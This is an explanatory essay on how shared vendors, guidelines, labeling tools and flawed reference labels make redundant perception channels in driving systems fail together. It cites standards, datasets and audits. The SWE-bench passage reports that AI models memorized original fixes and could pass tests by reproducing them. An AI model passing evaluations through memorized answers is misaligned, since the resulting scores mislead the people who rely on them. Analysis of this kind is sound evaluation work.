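The most obvious thing Mercor's customers can share is workers, and how many they share depends on how specialized the work is. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) gives the size of Mercor's network as more than 5 million experts, but the company pays only about 30,000 contractors on a given day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If two customers each got 100 people at random from those 30,000, they would most likely have nobody in common. If each got 100 radiologists at random from only 300 available, about 33 would work for both.

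A vendor may use the same instructors and training material for two customers even when no annotator works for both. An annotator who learns in a practice session to skip people inside parked cars will skip them on every project whose guideline doesn't cover the case. The more detailed a customer's own guideline is, the more it limits this effect.

Labeling software is another source of shared errors. It may suggest a default size for a newly labeled car, or fill in the boxes for frames between two that were labeled by hand, and any flaw in these functions recurs for every customer.

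A vendor's quality check can miss a mistake that all its annotators make. Suppose the vendor delivers a batch once reviewers find at least 95% of a sample correct. If wheelchair users are 1% of the people in the recordings and annotators mislabel all of them, the batch would still be 99% correct if it had no other errors. A sample of 200 people would include about two wheelchair users, and a reviewer who had taken the same course as the annotators might approve those labels too. Both customers would then get the same mistake in a batch that had passed its quality check.

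### What customers of different vendors may still share

Freelancers can work for several vendors. In The Verge's reporting on data workers, excerpted by Longreads, a writer advises staying on the right side of "each platform's unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". This suggests that people move between platforms, though it doesn't show how many do.

One vendor may also supply another. Felicis, an investor in Mercor, recounts that Mercor began in this business by recruiting more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI, who then worked on projects for the leading labs. Mercor later stopped going through Scale AI and approached AI companies directly. While Mercor was still recruiting for Scale AI, a lab that hired both companies to get two independent groups of annotators could have received engineers chosen by the same recruiter through the same interviews. A customer can't tell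 this from the vendors' names, so it has to ask or restrict subcontracting in the contract.

Annotators at unconnected vendors may also consult the same language model without telling anyone. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts and looked for signs of machine-written text, such as pasting instead of typing. From a few dozen summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the rate at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using a model. Asking them not to use one and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. Summaries written with a model were of high quality but more alike than those written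 without one.

Those numbers are out of date. They come from a writing task in which a chatbot saved a lot of effort, so they are weak evidence about tasks like drawing boxes around cars. For the written answers and gradings that Mercor sells, the temptation to use a chatbot is at least as strong today, because models have become much better at such work.

This matters even if the model is no worse than the people. Suppose annotators at two vendors are each wrong on 10% of items, independently, so both are wrong on 1%. Now suppose a third of the answers at each vendor come from the same language model, which is also wrong on 10% of items, independently of the annotators. For one item in nine, both vendors deliver the model's answer, and both are wrong on 10% of those items. Joint errors double from 1% to 2% of all items, and the failure correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.11. Each vendor's own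 error rate is still 10%, so its quality statistics would not show the change.

A vendor that monitors its workers' screens could catch much of this use of models to produce labels. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitors contractors' computers and that the breach exposed screenshots from them. Mercor disputes this, in part by calling the suits' claims speculative. If the allegations are true, the monitoring that could keep model-generated labels out of the data also created more material for the thieves to steal.

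### Giving each channel its own vendor

A developer who wants to reduce these overlaps can have one vendor label the data for channel A and another label the data for channel B. This changes some of the shared elements and leaves others as they were:

| Shared element | With a separate vendor for each channel |
| --- | --- |
| Instructors, reviewers and acceptance standard | No longer shared |
| Labeling software | No longer shared, unless both vendors license the same product |
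| Workers | Fewer in common, but freelancers may work for both |
| Subcontractors | Still shared if both vendors use the same one |
| Language models that workers consult | Probably still shared |
| The developer's guideline | Still shared, unless there are two |
| Objects that are hard to see | Still shared |

The last two rows may well account for most of the joint errors. Rädsch and colleagues compared five labeling providers and found that better instructions reduced severe errors at every one.

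Each vendor's labels should also go to only one channel. Buying from several vendors helps keep work going if one of them fails, but a developer who pools all the labels and trains both channels on the pool gains no separation. Similarly, when companies spread their purchases across the same vendors, each company can protect itself while the group becomes more alike. If four labs each buy a quarter of their data from each of the same four vendors, no lab depends heavily on any vendor, but every vendor's habits are present in every lab's models. If each lab used a different vendor for everything, each would be more exposed to that vendor's mistakes but would share none of them with the other labs.

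The drawbacks of using a second vendor are mostly practical. The developer has to negotiate with, instruct and audit another company, and loses some of its volume discount. The labels will differ in small ways that make the channels disagree about harmless things. Confidential recordings also end up in more places. If each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, using two vendors raises the chance of at least one breach from 2% to about 4%. The chance that every vendor is out of action falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the Mercor case is a reason to doubt that figure, because the attack came through a library that, by one estimate cited by The Next Web, is present in 36% of cloud environments. A second vendor could easily have been using it too.

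Developers mostly have to guess whether the gain justifies these costs, because there are few direct measurements of how much two vendors' errors overlap. A developer could measure this fairly cheaply, since labeling errors are far more common than failures of finished channels. Suppose both vendors label the same 1,000 distant pedestrians and each misses 50. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about two or three of the same pedestrians. If they miss 20 of the same pedestrians, ρ is about 0.37, and a second vendor is worth much less than it seemed. To measure the overlap, the developer needs to know the pedestrians' true positions from a source other than the two vendors, for example by having staff with position trackers walk through the scene.

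## Annotation suppliers under automotive safety standards

Often, a carmaker sets the requirements for a perception system, a first-tier supplier builds it, and a second-tier supplier labels the training data. The safety standards and contracts that govern this chain mostly concern the quality of each supplier's own work, so a developer who wants two labeling suppliers to make different mistakes has to write that into the agreement.

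### Eighteen types of annotation error

The 20 specialists whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed came from all along this chain, including a carmaker and a labeling company, and from research institutes. The researchers divided more than 50 hours of transcripts into about 1,050 passages and sorted the problems they found by whether they affected the completeness, accuracy or consistency of the labels. After merging similar problems and dropping those with three mentions or fewer, they had 18 types of error:

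| Dimension | Error type | Causes that interviewees gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Missing attributes | Unclear requirements, tired annotators |
| Completeness | Missing feedback loop | Weak communication, rare reviews |
| Completeness | Privacy and compliance omissions | Unclear rules, no anonymization tools |
| Completeness | Omitted edge cases | No way to flag unusual scenes |
| Completeness | Selection bias | No plan for diverse recordings |
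| Completeness | Unsynchronized sensors | No checks of timestamps or calibration |
| Accuracy | Wrong class | Unclear boundaries between classes |
| Accuracy | Bounding-box errors | Vague rules for hidden objects, unstable tools |
| Accuracy | Wrong level of detail | Outdated class lists |
| Accuracy | Insufficient guidance | Incomplete or changing rules |
| Accuracy | Bias-driven errors | Too much trust in automatic labels |
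| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators | Subjective judgment, vague definitions |
| Consistency | Ambiguous instructions | Overlong guidelines, missing criteria |
| Consistency | Not knowing the labels' purpose | Poor onboarding and communication |
| Consistency | Misaligned hand-offs | Undocumented agreements between companies |
| Consistency | Limited review and logging | Cost, too few reviewers |
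| Consistency | Lack of common standards | Every company follows its own guideline |
| Consistency | Misalignment between sensor types | Poor calibration, different sampling times |

An error that arises before the work is split between two labeling teams can reach both channels. The head of research at one supplier described using a class list from the United States that had no trams. If a developer gave that list to two teams, neither could label a tram correctly. Edge cases omitted from a shared guideline affect both teams in the same way. Another interviewee said that a carmaker's requirements can be incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. An error introduced by a first-tier supplier can reach both teams, but one made inside a labeling company affects only that company's labels.

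Ambiguous instructions can also make two channels fail together, though less obviously. One interviewee's guideline left it unclear whether annotators should label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Annotators at two companies using such a guideline might guess, and not always the same way. Both channels would then learn from contradictory labels for the same kind of person, so both would tend to be unreliable for such pedestrians.

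A missing feedback loop lets existing errors continue. A quality expert at the labeling company said that teams repeated mistakes because they could not adjust their approach during annotation. If two teams follow the same rule and neither can report that it makes no sense, both will keep applying it.

Clearer guidelines also have limits. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same interviews, quotes a data scientist who found it contradictory to ask for guidelines that are concise and cover every detail. A perception expert at the labeling company objected to making annotators read 140 pages. Budgets add to the problem. One company halved its manual reviews, and wrong classes went unnoticed in the unchecked data.

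The interviews show where errors can arise, but Saeeda and colleagues did not measure how often they occur or whether two suppliers make them on the same objects. Ranking problems by mentions can also hide serious ones. For example, objects that a large labeling model overlooks could be missing from both channels' labels, but this problem came up too rarely to make the list. Four industry experts later reviewed the list. One called it a "failure-mode catalogue", and another suggested adding a matrix of severity and probability, which would make it more useful for safety analysis. One of the paper's authors works for the labeling company Kognic.

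### What the standards require

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is the car industry's main standard for functional safety. Clause 5 of Part 8 covers development that a customer shares with suppliers. The customer must evaluate whether a supplier can develop components of comparable complexity and risk under the standard. The evidence can include the supplier's quality management system, its past performance and earlier safety assessments. Customer and supplier then record their responsibilities in a development interface agreement. The requirements also apply to subcontractors at every level.

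A note to the clause exempts purchases that give the supplier no responsibility for safety. A developer that buys labels as an ordinary service could therefore conclude that the clause does not cover its labeling vendor. Even a developer that applies the clause may find it hard to compare vendors, since the labeling company's quality expert told Saeeda and colleagues that the market has no universal benchmark. A supplier evaluation also covers only one company at a time, so two vendors can both pass while using the same subcontractor.

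*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ford handled development interface agreements for driver assistance systems. For each document, the customer and supplier agree on who is responsible for it, when and how they exchange it, and how closely the customer reviews it. Frese and colleagues also recommend that assessors examine engineering documents as well as process descriptions. Their suppliers made electronic control units, but the same approach applies to labeling vendors. An assessor could ask a vendor for its log of annotators' questions and a sample of difficult images, which reveal more than a certificate does.

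Clause 7 of ISO 26262 Part 9 covers the analysis of dependent failures, so it is the most relevant clause to redundant channels. According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, this analysis determines whether a single cause could affect elements that should be independent and so violate a safety goal. ISO expanded its guidance on the analysis in the 2018 edition, which has an annex on identifying dependent failures.

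Researchers soon applied these ideas to machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended redundant pedestrian recognizers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them would reveal possible failures. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) interpreted "diverse software design", one of the standard's error-detection methods, as covering both models and training data. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) adapted the dependent failures report, giving the example of two networks that could both fail because they use the same camera. The same reasoning applies to two networks trained on the same labels. Separate training sets can still share an annotation guideline, so the analysis should list guidelines, labeling vendors and labeling models as possible common causes.

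ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, devotes a clause to data. Hawkins (2025) lists the clause's requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must define a life cycle for their datasets and analyze how gaps or defects in the data could violate a safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that include countermeasures, and be able to trace each one to a safety requirement for the AI system.

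Hawkins illustrates this with a detector for British road signs. One of its dataset requirements is that a bounding box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developers train annotators in this rule and check a random sample of boxes. People who took no part in development create the verification data, which separates testing from development but not one channel from another. The detector also starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. If a second channel started from the same network, the two would share whatever it had learned, and none of the example's five dataset requirements would reveal this.

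*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable limits, because existing standards provide only high-level guidance.

Part 4 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC 5259-4, 2024) covers labeling in the most detail, though it is not specific to cars. In the final draft, clause 8 covers labeling specifications, participants' roles, tools, task assignment, quality checks and revising results. The series defines data quality as meeting the organization's requirements for a specified context. Labels that correctly follow a faulty requirement can therefore count as good data, although under the draft, data should also suit the task.

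Automotive SPICE, a scheme for rating suppliers' development processes, added processes for machine learning in version 4.0, which the German automotive industry association VDA published in 2023. One of them, SUP.11, covers managing machine learning data. Assessors check whether a supplier has set quality criteria for its data, processed and annotated the data according to the project's requirements, and verified the result.

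| Standard | Does it require correct labels? | Does it require independence between channels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262-8, clause 5 | No, it allocates responsibilities | No |
| ISO 26262-9, clause 7 | No | Yes, where the safety design relies on it |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | Indirectly, through dataset requirements | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4, clause 8 | Yes, as judged by the organization's own requirements | No |
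| Automotive SPICE 4.0, SUP.11 | Yes, as judged by the project's own requirements | No |

Label quality and channel independence are covered in different documents, and the developer has to connect them. The revision of ISO 26262 could connect them in the standard itself. ISO has marked Parts 8 and 9 for revision and registered the project for Part 9 in October 2024.

It is unclear how far companies follow the newer data standards. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that the automotive sector had not yet adopted the data-driven processes that general AI standards describe. Saeeda and colleagues report that companies often use ISO/IEC 5259 and ISO 26262 alongside their own rules, but also quote a researcher at a supplier who said that annotation requirements were mostly defined ad hoc.

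### Writing annotation requirements with DARS

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to write such requirements. The first of its two parts is a negotiation card that the developer and the labeling vendor fill in together before work begins. The card's six fields cover the system's objectives, operating conditions and sampling, legal constraints, tools and classes, quality checks, and control of the guideline.

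The second part turns these agreements into instructions. Each one states what the annotator sees, the setting, and what to do. It also gives the reason, a test of whether annotators followed the instruction, and a picture. For example, if something hides a pedestrian's legs, the annotator draws the box down to where the feet should be, because the software needs that point to predict the person's path.

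Peng and colleagues worked through an example for automatic emergency braking. Annotators must find more than 99% of road users, and more than 95% of their pedestrian and rider labels must be correct. The card sets minimum shares for groups that datasets often underrepresent, including 10% for wheelchair users and 5% for children. It also defines people who push a bicycle or scooter as pedestrians, which resolves one of the cases that can mislead two channels at once. Every batch carries the version number of the guideline, and annotators must retrain after a major change.

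Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS using this simplified example and a comparison with Saeeda and colleagues' 18 error types. They counted 44 root causes behind the errors and judged that the card addresses 29 and the individual instructions address 18, with some overlap. They found at least one remedy for every error type. But they were judging their own method, and Saeeda worked on both papers. Nobody has yet measured whether annotators make fewer mistakes with DARS. Peng and colleagues plan to try it in working annotation projects, and they acknowledge that it can't prevent fatigue or too much trust in automatic labels.

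DARS aims to give all annotators and teams a single source of truth, which should make their labels more consistent. But if two redundant channels use the same source, they also share its mistakes. The developer could reduce this risk by having different people negotiate a separate card for each channel. Even then, none of the six fields covers what the two vendors have in common, such as subcontractors or labeling models.

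### A draft agreement for two pedestrian channels

Suppose a developer has two pedestrian detectors and pays a different vendor to label the data for each. The annotation part of each vendor's interface agreement might look like this, with invented limits:

| Item | Draft text | Common cause it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline ownership | A named employee of the developer owns this channel's guideline and answers questions about it. A different employee does so for the other channel. | A wrong rule or answer that reaches both channels |
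| Guideline versions | Every batch carries the version number of its guideline. The owner records the reason for each change. | A faulty change that both guidelines adopt |
| Separation of staff | Nobody who labels, reviews or trains annotators for this channel does so for the other. | Shared habits and misunderstandings |
| Subcontractors | The vendor names all subcontractors and recruiters before work begins and adds others only with the developer's consent. | The same annotators working for both vendors |
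| Labeling models | The vendor names every model that proposes, completes or checks labels, including its version and the network it started from. Annotators use no other models. | Objects that the same model misses in both datasets |
| Error targets by class | Annotators miss at most 1% of people in each group: adults, children, wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles, and people who are more than half hidden. | Errors about a small group that both vendors' averages conceal |
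| Audit rights | The developer may inspect logs and training material, and may have outsiders label a sample of whole images without seeing the vendor's labels. | Mistakes that both vendors' reviewers accept |
| Notice of defects | Within five working days of finding a recurring error, the vendor reports the affected batches, guideline version and tools. The developer then checks the other channel's labels. | A known defect that remains in the second channel |

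The disclosures are useful only if the developer checks them against each other for overlaps, because neither vendor knows whom the other has hired or which models it uses. Such overlaps can arise when one company recruits annotators for another, as Mercor did for Scale AI.

Peng and colleagues' 99% target covers all road users together. If children are 5% of them, annotators could miss almost a fifth of the children and still meet the target, provided they found everyone else. The draft therefore sets a target for each group.

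Labels for small groups also take a long time to audit. To show with 95% confidence that annotators miss fewer than 1% of children, an auditor needs to check about 300 children and find that all of them were labeled. In Peng and colleagues' example, the auditor checks 10% of each weekly batch of 1,000 frames. If each frame contains five people on average and 5% of them are children, the 100 audited frames contain about 25 children, so checking 300 takes 12 weeks. Choosing frames with children in them would be faster, but the choice must not depend on the vendor's labels, or the audit will skip frames in which annotators missed the only child.

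Defect reports can spread errors as well as stop them. If one vendor proposes a correction and the developer forwards it to the other vendor without checking it, any mistake in the correction becomes a new common cause of failure.

### When two good suppliers follow one faulty rule

Even a carefully written rule can lead two vendors to leave out the same people. One instruction in Peng and colleagues' example is to ignore anything on a reflective surface if the three-dimensional data shows no matching physical object. This is sensible because a car should not brake for a reflection in a shop window. But if a pedestrian is standing behind the glass of a bus shelter and the lidar doesn't detect them, careful annotators at both vendors could mistake the person for a reflection and leave them out. The acceptance test for this rule checks for reflections that annotators labeled by mistake, so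 it would not reveal the missing person.

Suppose such people are 0.5% of all pedestrians, and both vendors leave out every one of them. Each vendor also misses 0.4% of the other pedestrians by chance. Each vendor then finds 99.1% of pedestrians, above the 99% target. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 0.008% of pedestrians. The actual share is about 0.5%, roughly 60 times as high, and ρ is about 0.55. An auditor who applied the same rule would not count the people behind glass as missing and would score each vendor at 99.6%.

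Using separate staff, subcontractors and labeling models would not change this result. A second guideline would help only if its author handled reflections differently, and two employees of the same company may well think of the same rule. Before either vendor starts work, the developer could have someone outside both labeling projects look for people each rule would wrongly exclude.

Signed agreements, audit reports and version logs are evidence of how people made the labels, but they don't measure how often the finished channels fail together. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) design a two-channel obstacle detector for driverless freight trains. To make the channels independent, they prefer to build one without AI but accept two differently trained networks. In either case, they also require a statistical test of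 independence.

Such a test can reveal strong dependence but can't easily rule out small correlations. Its labels must also include the people behind the glass, and they won't if its annotators followed the same rule.

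## Testing against a reference that contains the same errors

Developers measure how often two channels fail together by testing both against a reference set, labeled data that neither trained on. If the reference omits the same objects as the training labels, both channels can miss those objects without lowering their scores. In the study that measured the influence of proposed classes, Penquitt and colleagues also counted the objects missing from the labels of KITTI, COCO, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, four image collections that researchers commonly use for both training and testing.

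### Objects missing from four collections

Three crowdworkers, one after another, marked objects with points, and others drew and checked a box around each point. Each box got at least 11 votes on its class, and the new labels included the box if one class got more than half of them. Experts searched 600 images from each collection (500 for Cityscapes) to estimate how much each set of labels still missed.

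| Collection | Boxes, original | Boxes, new | Change | Objects missed, original | Objects missed, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Part of the increase comes from different rules. Like Ma and colleagues' relabeling of COCO, the new labels box each object separately instead of boxing groups, so the number of labeled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039. The total can also change little while the counts for individual classes change a lot. In the Cityscapes validation images, which workers labeled from scratch, the total rose by only 2%, but the number of bicycles rose by 59% (some had been inside group labels). The number of cars fell by 13%, mostly because the new labels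 leave out objects without a clear majority.

The COCO figures are not quite consistent. If the new labels contain 40% more objects, the original labels lacked about 29% of the objects in the new set, yet the experts found only 13.1% missing. The experts counted about 8 objects per image, compared with 10 in the new labels, so they apparently applied a narrower standard for what needed a box.

Penquitt and colleagues then scored six published detectors against both sets of labels. For the new labels, they counted only objects on which at least 80% of the votes agreed. Scores run from 0 to 100:

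| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The rankings change little on COCO, where only neighbors trade places, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moves from fourth to first under the new labels. The paper's description of the rankings as largely stable therefore fits only COCO. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had trained on KITTI's original labels, while the other three models recognize classes from their names and had no special training on KITTI. RT-DETR scores 49 points higher than Grounding DINO on the original labels but 12 points lower on the new ones, so a developer's choice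 between them would depend on which labels were used.

After the team retrained them on the new KITTI labels, the first three detectors gained 28 to 34 points on the new labels and lost 36 to 44 on the old ones. Much of a KITTI score therefore depends on whether the detector has learned the conventions of the test labels. Missing small objects explain only part of this, because RT-DETR's score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. The two groups of annotators probably also drew boxes and separated classes differently.

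### KITTI's ignored regions

The 60% increase makes KITTI look more dangerous than it is. KITTI's creators marked some difficult areas of the images as "don't care" regions, where they labeled nothing and which tests should ignore. Penquitt and colleagues labeled these areas too. Their counts of missing boxes, as a share of the original boxes, depend heavily on what one includes:

| Missing boxes | Whole image | Outside the ignored regions |
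| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, with at least 80% of the votes | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The limits on size and agreement alone reduce the figure to 2.4%, and leaving out the ignored regions lowers it further. But an adult about 30 meters away is roughly 40 pixels tall in KITTI's images, so the stricter count leaves out most people farther away than that, whom a fast car needs to detect. In an earlier check of KITTI's pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found that 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate.

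An ignored region is also less misleading than an ordinary gap, because the developer knows the channels are untested in that part of the image and the region doesn't produce wrong scores.

### How a missing pedestrian changes the score

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road and the reference has no box there, and the area isn't marked as one to ignore. Two channels can then get these scores:

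| What the channels do | What really happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both miss the person | Joint failure | Both correct |
| One finds the person | One channel covered for the other | A false alarm for the one that was right |
| Both find the person | Both were right | Two false alarms |

A hypothetical test with 10,000 pedestrians illustrates the effect on measured joint failure. The reference labels omit 200 of them, all of one kind, such as people partly hidden by parked cars. Channels A and B learned from labels that also omitted this kind of pedestrian, and each misses 90% of the 200. Channel C learned from labels that included them and misses 10%. Every channel misses 1% of the other pedestrians, and within each group the channels' misses are independent.

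| | A and B | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians both channels really miss | 163 | 19 |
| Joint misses in the test | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms for finding unlabeled people | 40 | 200 |

The measured joint misses are the same for both pairs, and A and C have five times as many false alarms, so the developer would choose A and B, the more dangerous pair. The true failure correlation ρ for A and B is 0.57, but the test estimate is near zero. Counting joint false alarms as joint failures would make the comparison even more misleading, because A and C would have 18 of them and A and B only two.

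The channels can also look more dependent than they are if the reference contains wrong labels that they have not learned, as may have happened with some of Gottschalk and colleagues' confidently classified letters. The direction of the bias depends on whether the channels learned the mistake. When the training labels and the reference come from the same vendor and guideline, the channels probably did learn it, and the pair will look better than it is.

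### Two programs with one list of definitions

A check can have the same defect it is meant to find, even when no machine learning is involved. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a comparison of two public catalogs of satellites and other objects launched into space. One result was the number of objects that one catalog listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit.

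Two programs calculated this number, one by processing the catalog files in Python and the other by querying a database built from those files. The system would not finish if their answers differed. They agreed on all seven figures they compared, but three were wrong. Both programs found 932 contradictions, but Rovai's current figure is 220.

Both programs had imported the same list of status codes that meant an object was no longer in orbit, and they treated every other code as "in orbit". But in one of the catalogs, a code only names the event that ended a phase of the flight. That catalog's main record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when it docked with another vehicle, so both programs classified it as still in orbit. The other catalog listed the spacecraft's landing, so the programs counted a contradiction even though the two records were consistent.

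No automatic check exposed the error. Rovai looked at the data again because the results "felt thin", and then read the catalog's explanation of its codes. The original list had relied on meanings inferred from the data. Correcting this lowered the figure to 261, which was also wrong, because the correction counted every exploded or collided object as destroyed, although later records list many of them as still in orbit. Reading the definitions line by line, and then using a file of later flight phases that neither program had used, lowered the figure to 220.

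Rovai had built three new checks after finding the first error, but none of them flagged the second. One listed the affected objects, but Rovai read the list as confirmation. An older check had also seemed reassuring because its total of 3,564 equaled the sum of six of the seven figures, but it had only counted the same records again.

Asking a language model for an independent check didn't help much either. Rovai showed the faulty program to three Claude models and had them write 75 new versions, in some cases telling them not to share any code with the original. Of these, 72 reproduced the 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the catalog's own definitions in the prompt. Only one version would have exposed the error, by stopping at the codes that nobody had classified.

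This single incident doesn't show how common such failures are. But an annotation guideline can cause the same kind of failure in a perception project as the list of codes did here, if the training labels and the reference both follow it.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A reference can be unsound even after careful expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model must change the code to solve a described problem, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it.

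OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
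- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

The choice of problems limits what this audit could find. Problems that a model often fails are a good place to look for tests that reject correct answers, but tests that accept wrong answers, which are more dangerous in safety testing, are more likely to be among the problems the model passes.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. Two models trained on the same public code could both pass this way, and their scores would overstate how well either can program.

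OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems were broken too, and the company withdrew the recommendation. This second audit did look for tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, much as a channel passes when it misses an unlabeled pedestrian. Engineers found this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all the problems, while the figure from OpenAI's AI agents was 4.1%.

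### A second set of labels or another sensor

A developer can have other people label the reference under their own guideline. This is affordable because a reference is usually much smaller than a training set. Penquitt and colleagues paid €22,500 for about 27,500 images (5,000 hours at €4.50 an hour), not counting the experts' time.

The new labels will also miss some objects. KITTI's original labels had 849 boxes with no counterpart in the new ones. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed these and judged 594 to be valid objects. Adding such boxes to the new COCO labels lowered the share of missed objects from 6.1% to 3.6%. Combining two separately made sets of labels, after checking where they differ, is therefore better than replacing one with the other.

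Software is a poor substitute for the second group of people. Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, corrected COCO's labels without manual relabeling and gained more than 200,000 boxes around small objects. Detectors trained on the corrected labels improved. But the method relies on a detector to propose objects, so a reference made this way could still lack whatever that detector misses, and channels with the same weakness would again look correct.

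The reference can also come from a sensor that neither channel uses. In a staged test, pedestrians could wear position trackers, or a drone could film the road from above. Such a reference could reveal people whom the camera and lidar both miss, as well as 3D boxes that are consistently misplaced. It would also fill a gap like the one in nuScenes, whose labels leave out anyone without a lidar or radar point. Rovai's final correction is the closest parallel among these cases, since it relied on a file that neither program had read.

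The main drawback is limited coverage, since only people taking part in the test will wear trackers and a drone can't see through trees. Someone also has to match the extra recordings to the car's in time and position, and a mistake here would affect the scores of both channels.

### Votes from many annotators

Soft labels record how the annotators' votes were divided instead of only the winning class, so a tester can use them to separate clear errors from debatable ones. Of the 22,710 boxes missing from KITTI, 13,105 had at least 80% of the votes, so annotators found the other 9,600 or so ambiguous. Collecting the standard 11 votes took about 18 seconds per object.

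But workers vote only on objects that someone has already marked, so soft labels don't help with a pedestrian everyone overlooked. They also don't help when everyone follows the same faulty rule. Penquitt and colleagues' workers voted only on the class of each object, not on the position of its box.

### Auditing disagreements with the reference

It takes less work to examine only the cases where all channels disagree with the reference, for example when they all find a person where it has none. In the invented test, however, A and B both find only 2 of the 200 unlabeled pedestrians, although together they find 38. A and C both find 18, and together they find 182. The audit should therefore include people found by only one channel, and it works much better when the channels have learned from different labels. Even two finds could be useful if they prompt the auditor to search for other people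 partly hidden by parked cars.

Automatic tools can suggest further labels to check, but they do worse on real errors than tests with simulated ones would suggest. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt and colleagues trained their error-finding network on labels that they had randomly deleted or altered, and then compared its performance on simulated and real errors:

| Errors in Cityscapes | Share of errors found | Share of warnings that were correct |
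| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | 95.8% | 40.2% |
| Real | 70.4% | 6.6% |

A reviewer would have to check about 15 warnings to find one real error. The 6.6% is too low, because the list of 459 real errors is incomplete and some of the "wrong" warnings may be right. The 70.4% may be too high, because the list contains only errors that this network or an older method had suggested and leaves out any that both overlooked. Two simpler methods also gave a smaller share of correct warnings on real errors, although they found a larger share of the errors. One of them was the older method, which had supplied half of the list.

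Randomly deleted labels are probably easier to find than real omissions, because most similar objects are still labeled. Real omissions often involve small or hidden objects, which annotators repeatedly leave unlabeled.

More recent tests on four datasets gave no better results. In COCO, checking a detector's apparent false alarms, sorted by confidence, found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of the checks found one. Three specialized tools found only 28% to 33% of the errors, and 14% to 35% of their checks found one. One of these tools, MetaDetect, beat the simple method on KITTI when Penquitt and colleagues counted only large, clear errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the label errors for pedestrians in KITTI.

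None of these audits will reveal the 162 unlabeled people whom A and B both miss, unless the tool uses a detector that can find them. To find the people the audits miss, the developer needs annotators to label a random sample of images blind, including images in which neither the reference nor either channel marks a person.

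## Tracing data origins: overlapping chest X-ray collections

A test can also mislead when its images are in the training data, and developers may not notice this if nobody recorded where the images came from. This happened repeatedly in 2020 and 2021, when researchers rushed to build models that detect COVID-19 in chest scans and trained many of them on whatever images were public.

### One collection under several names

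*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) found 2,212 papers on such models from January to early October 2020. After duplicates and irrelevant papers were removed, 319 remained. Only 61 (62 in the published version) documented their methods well enough for a detailed review. None of the models was fit for clinical use.

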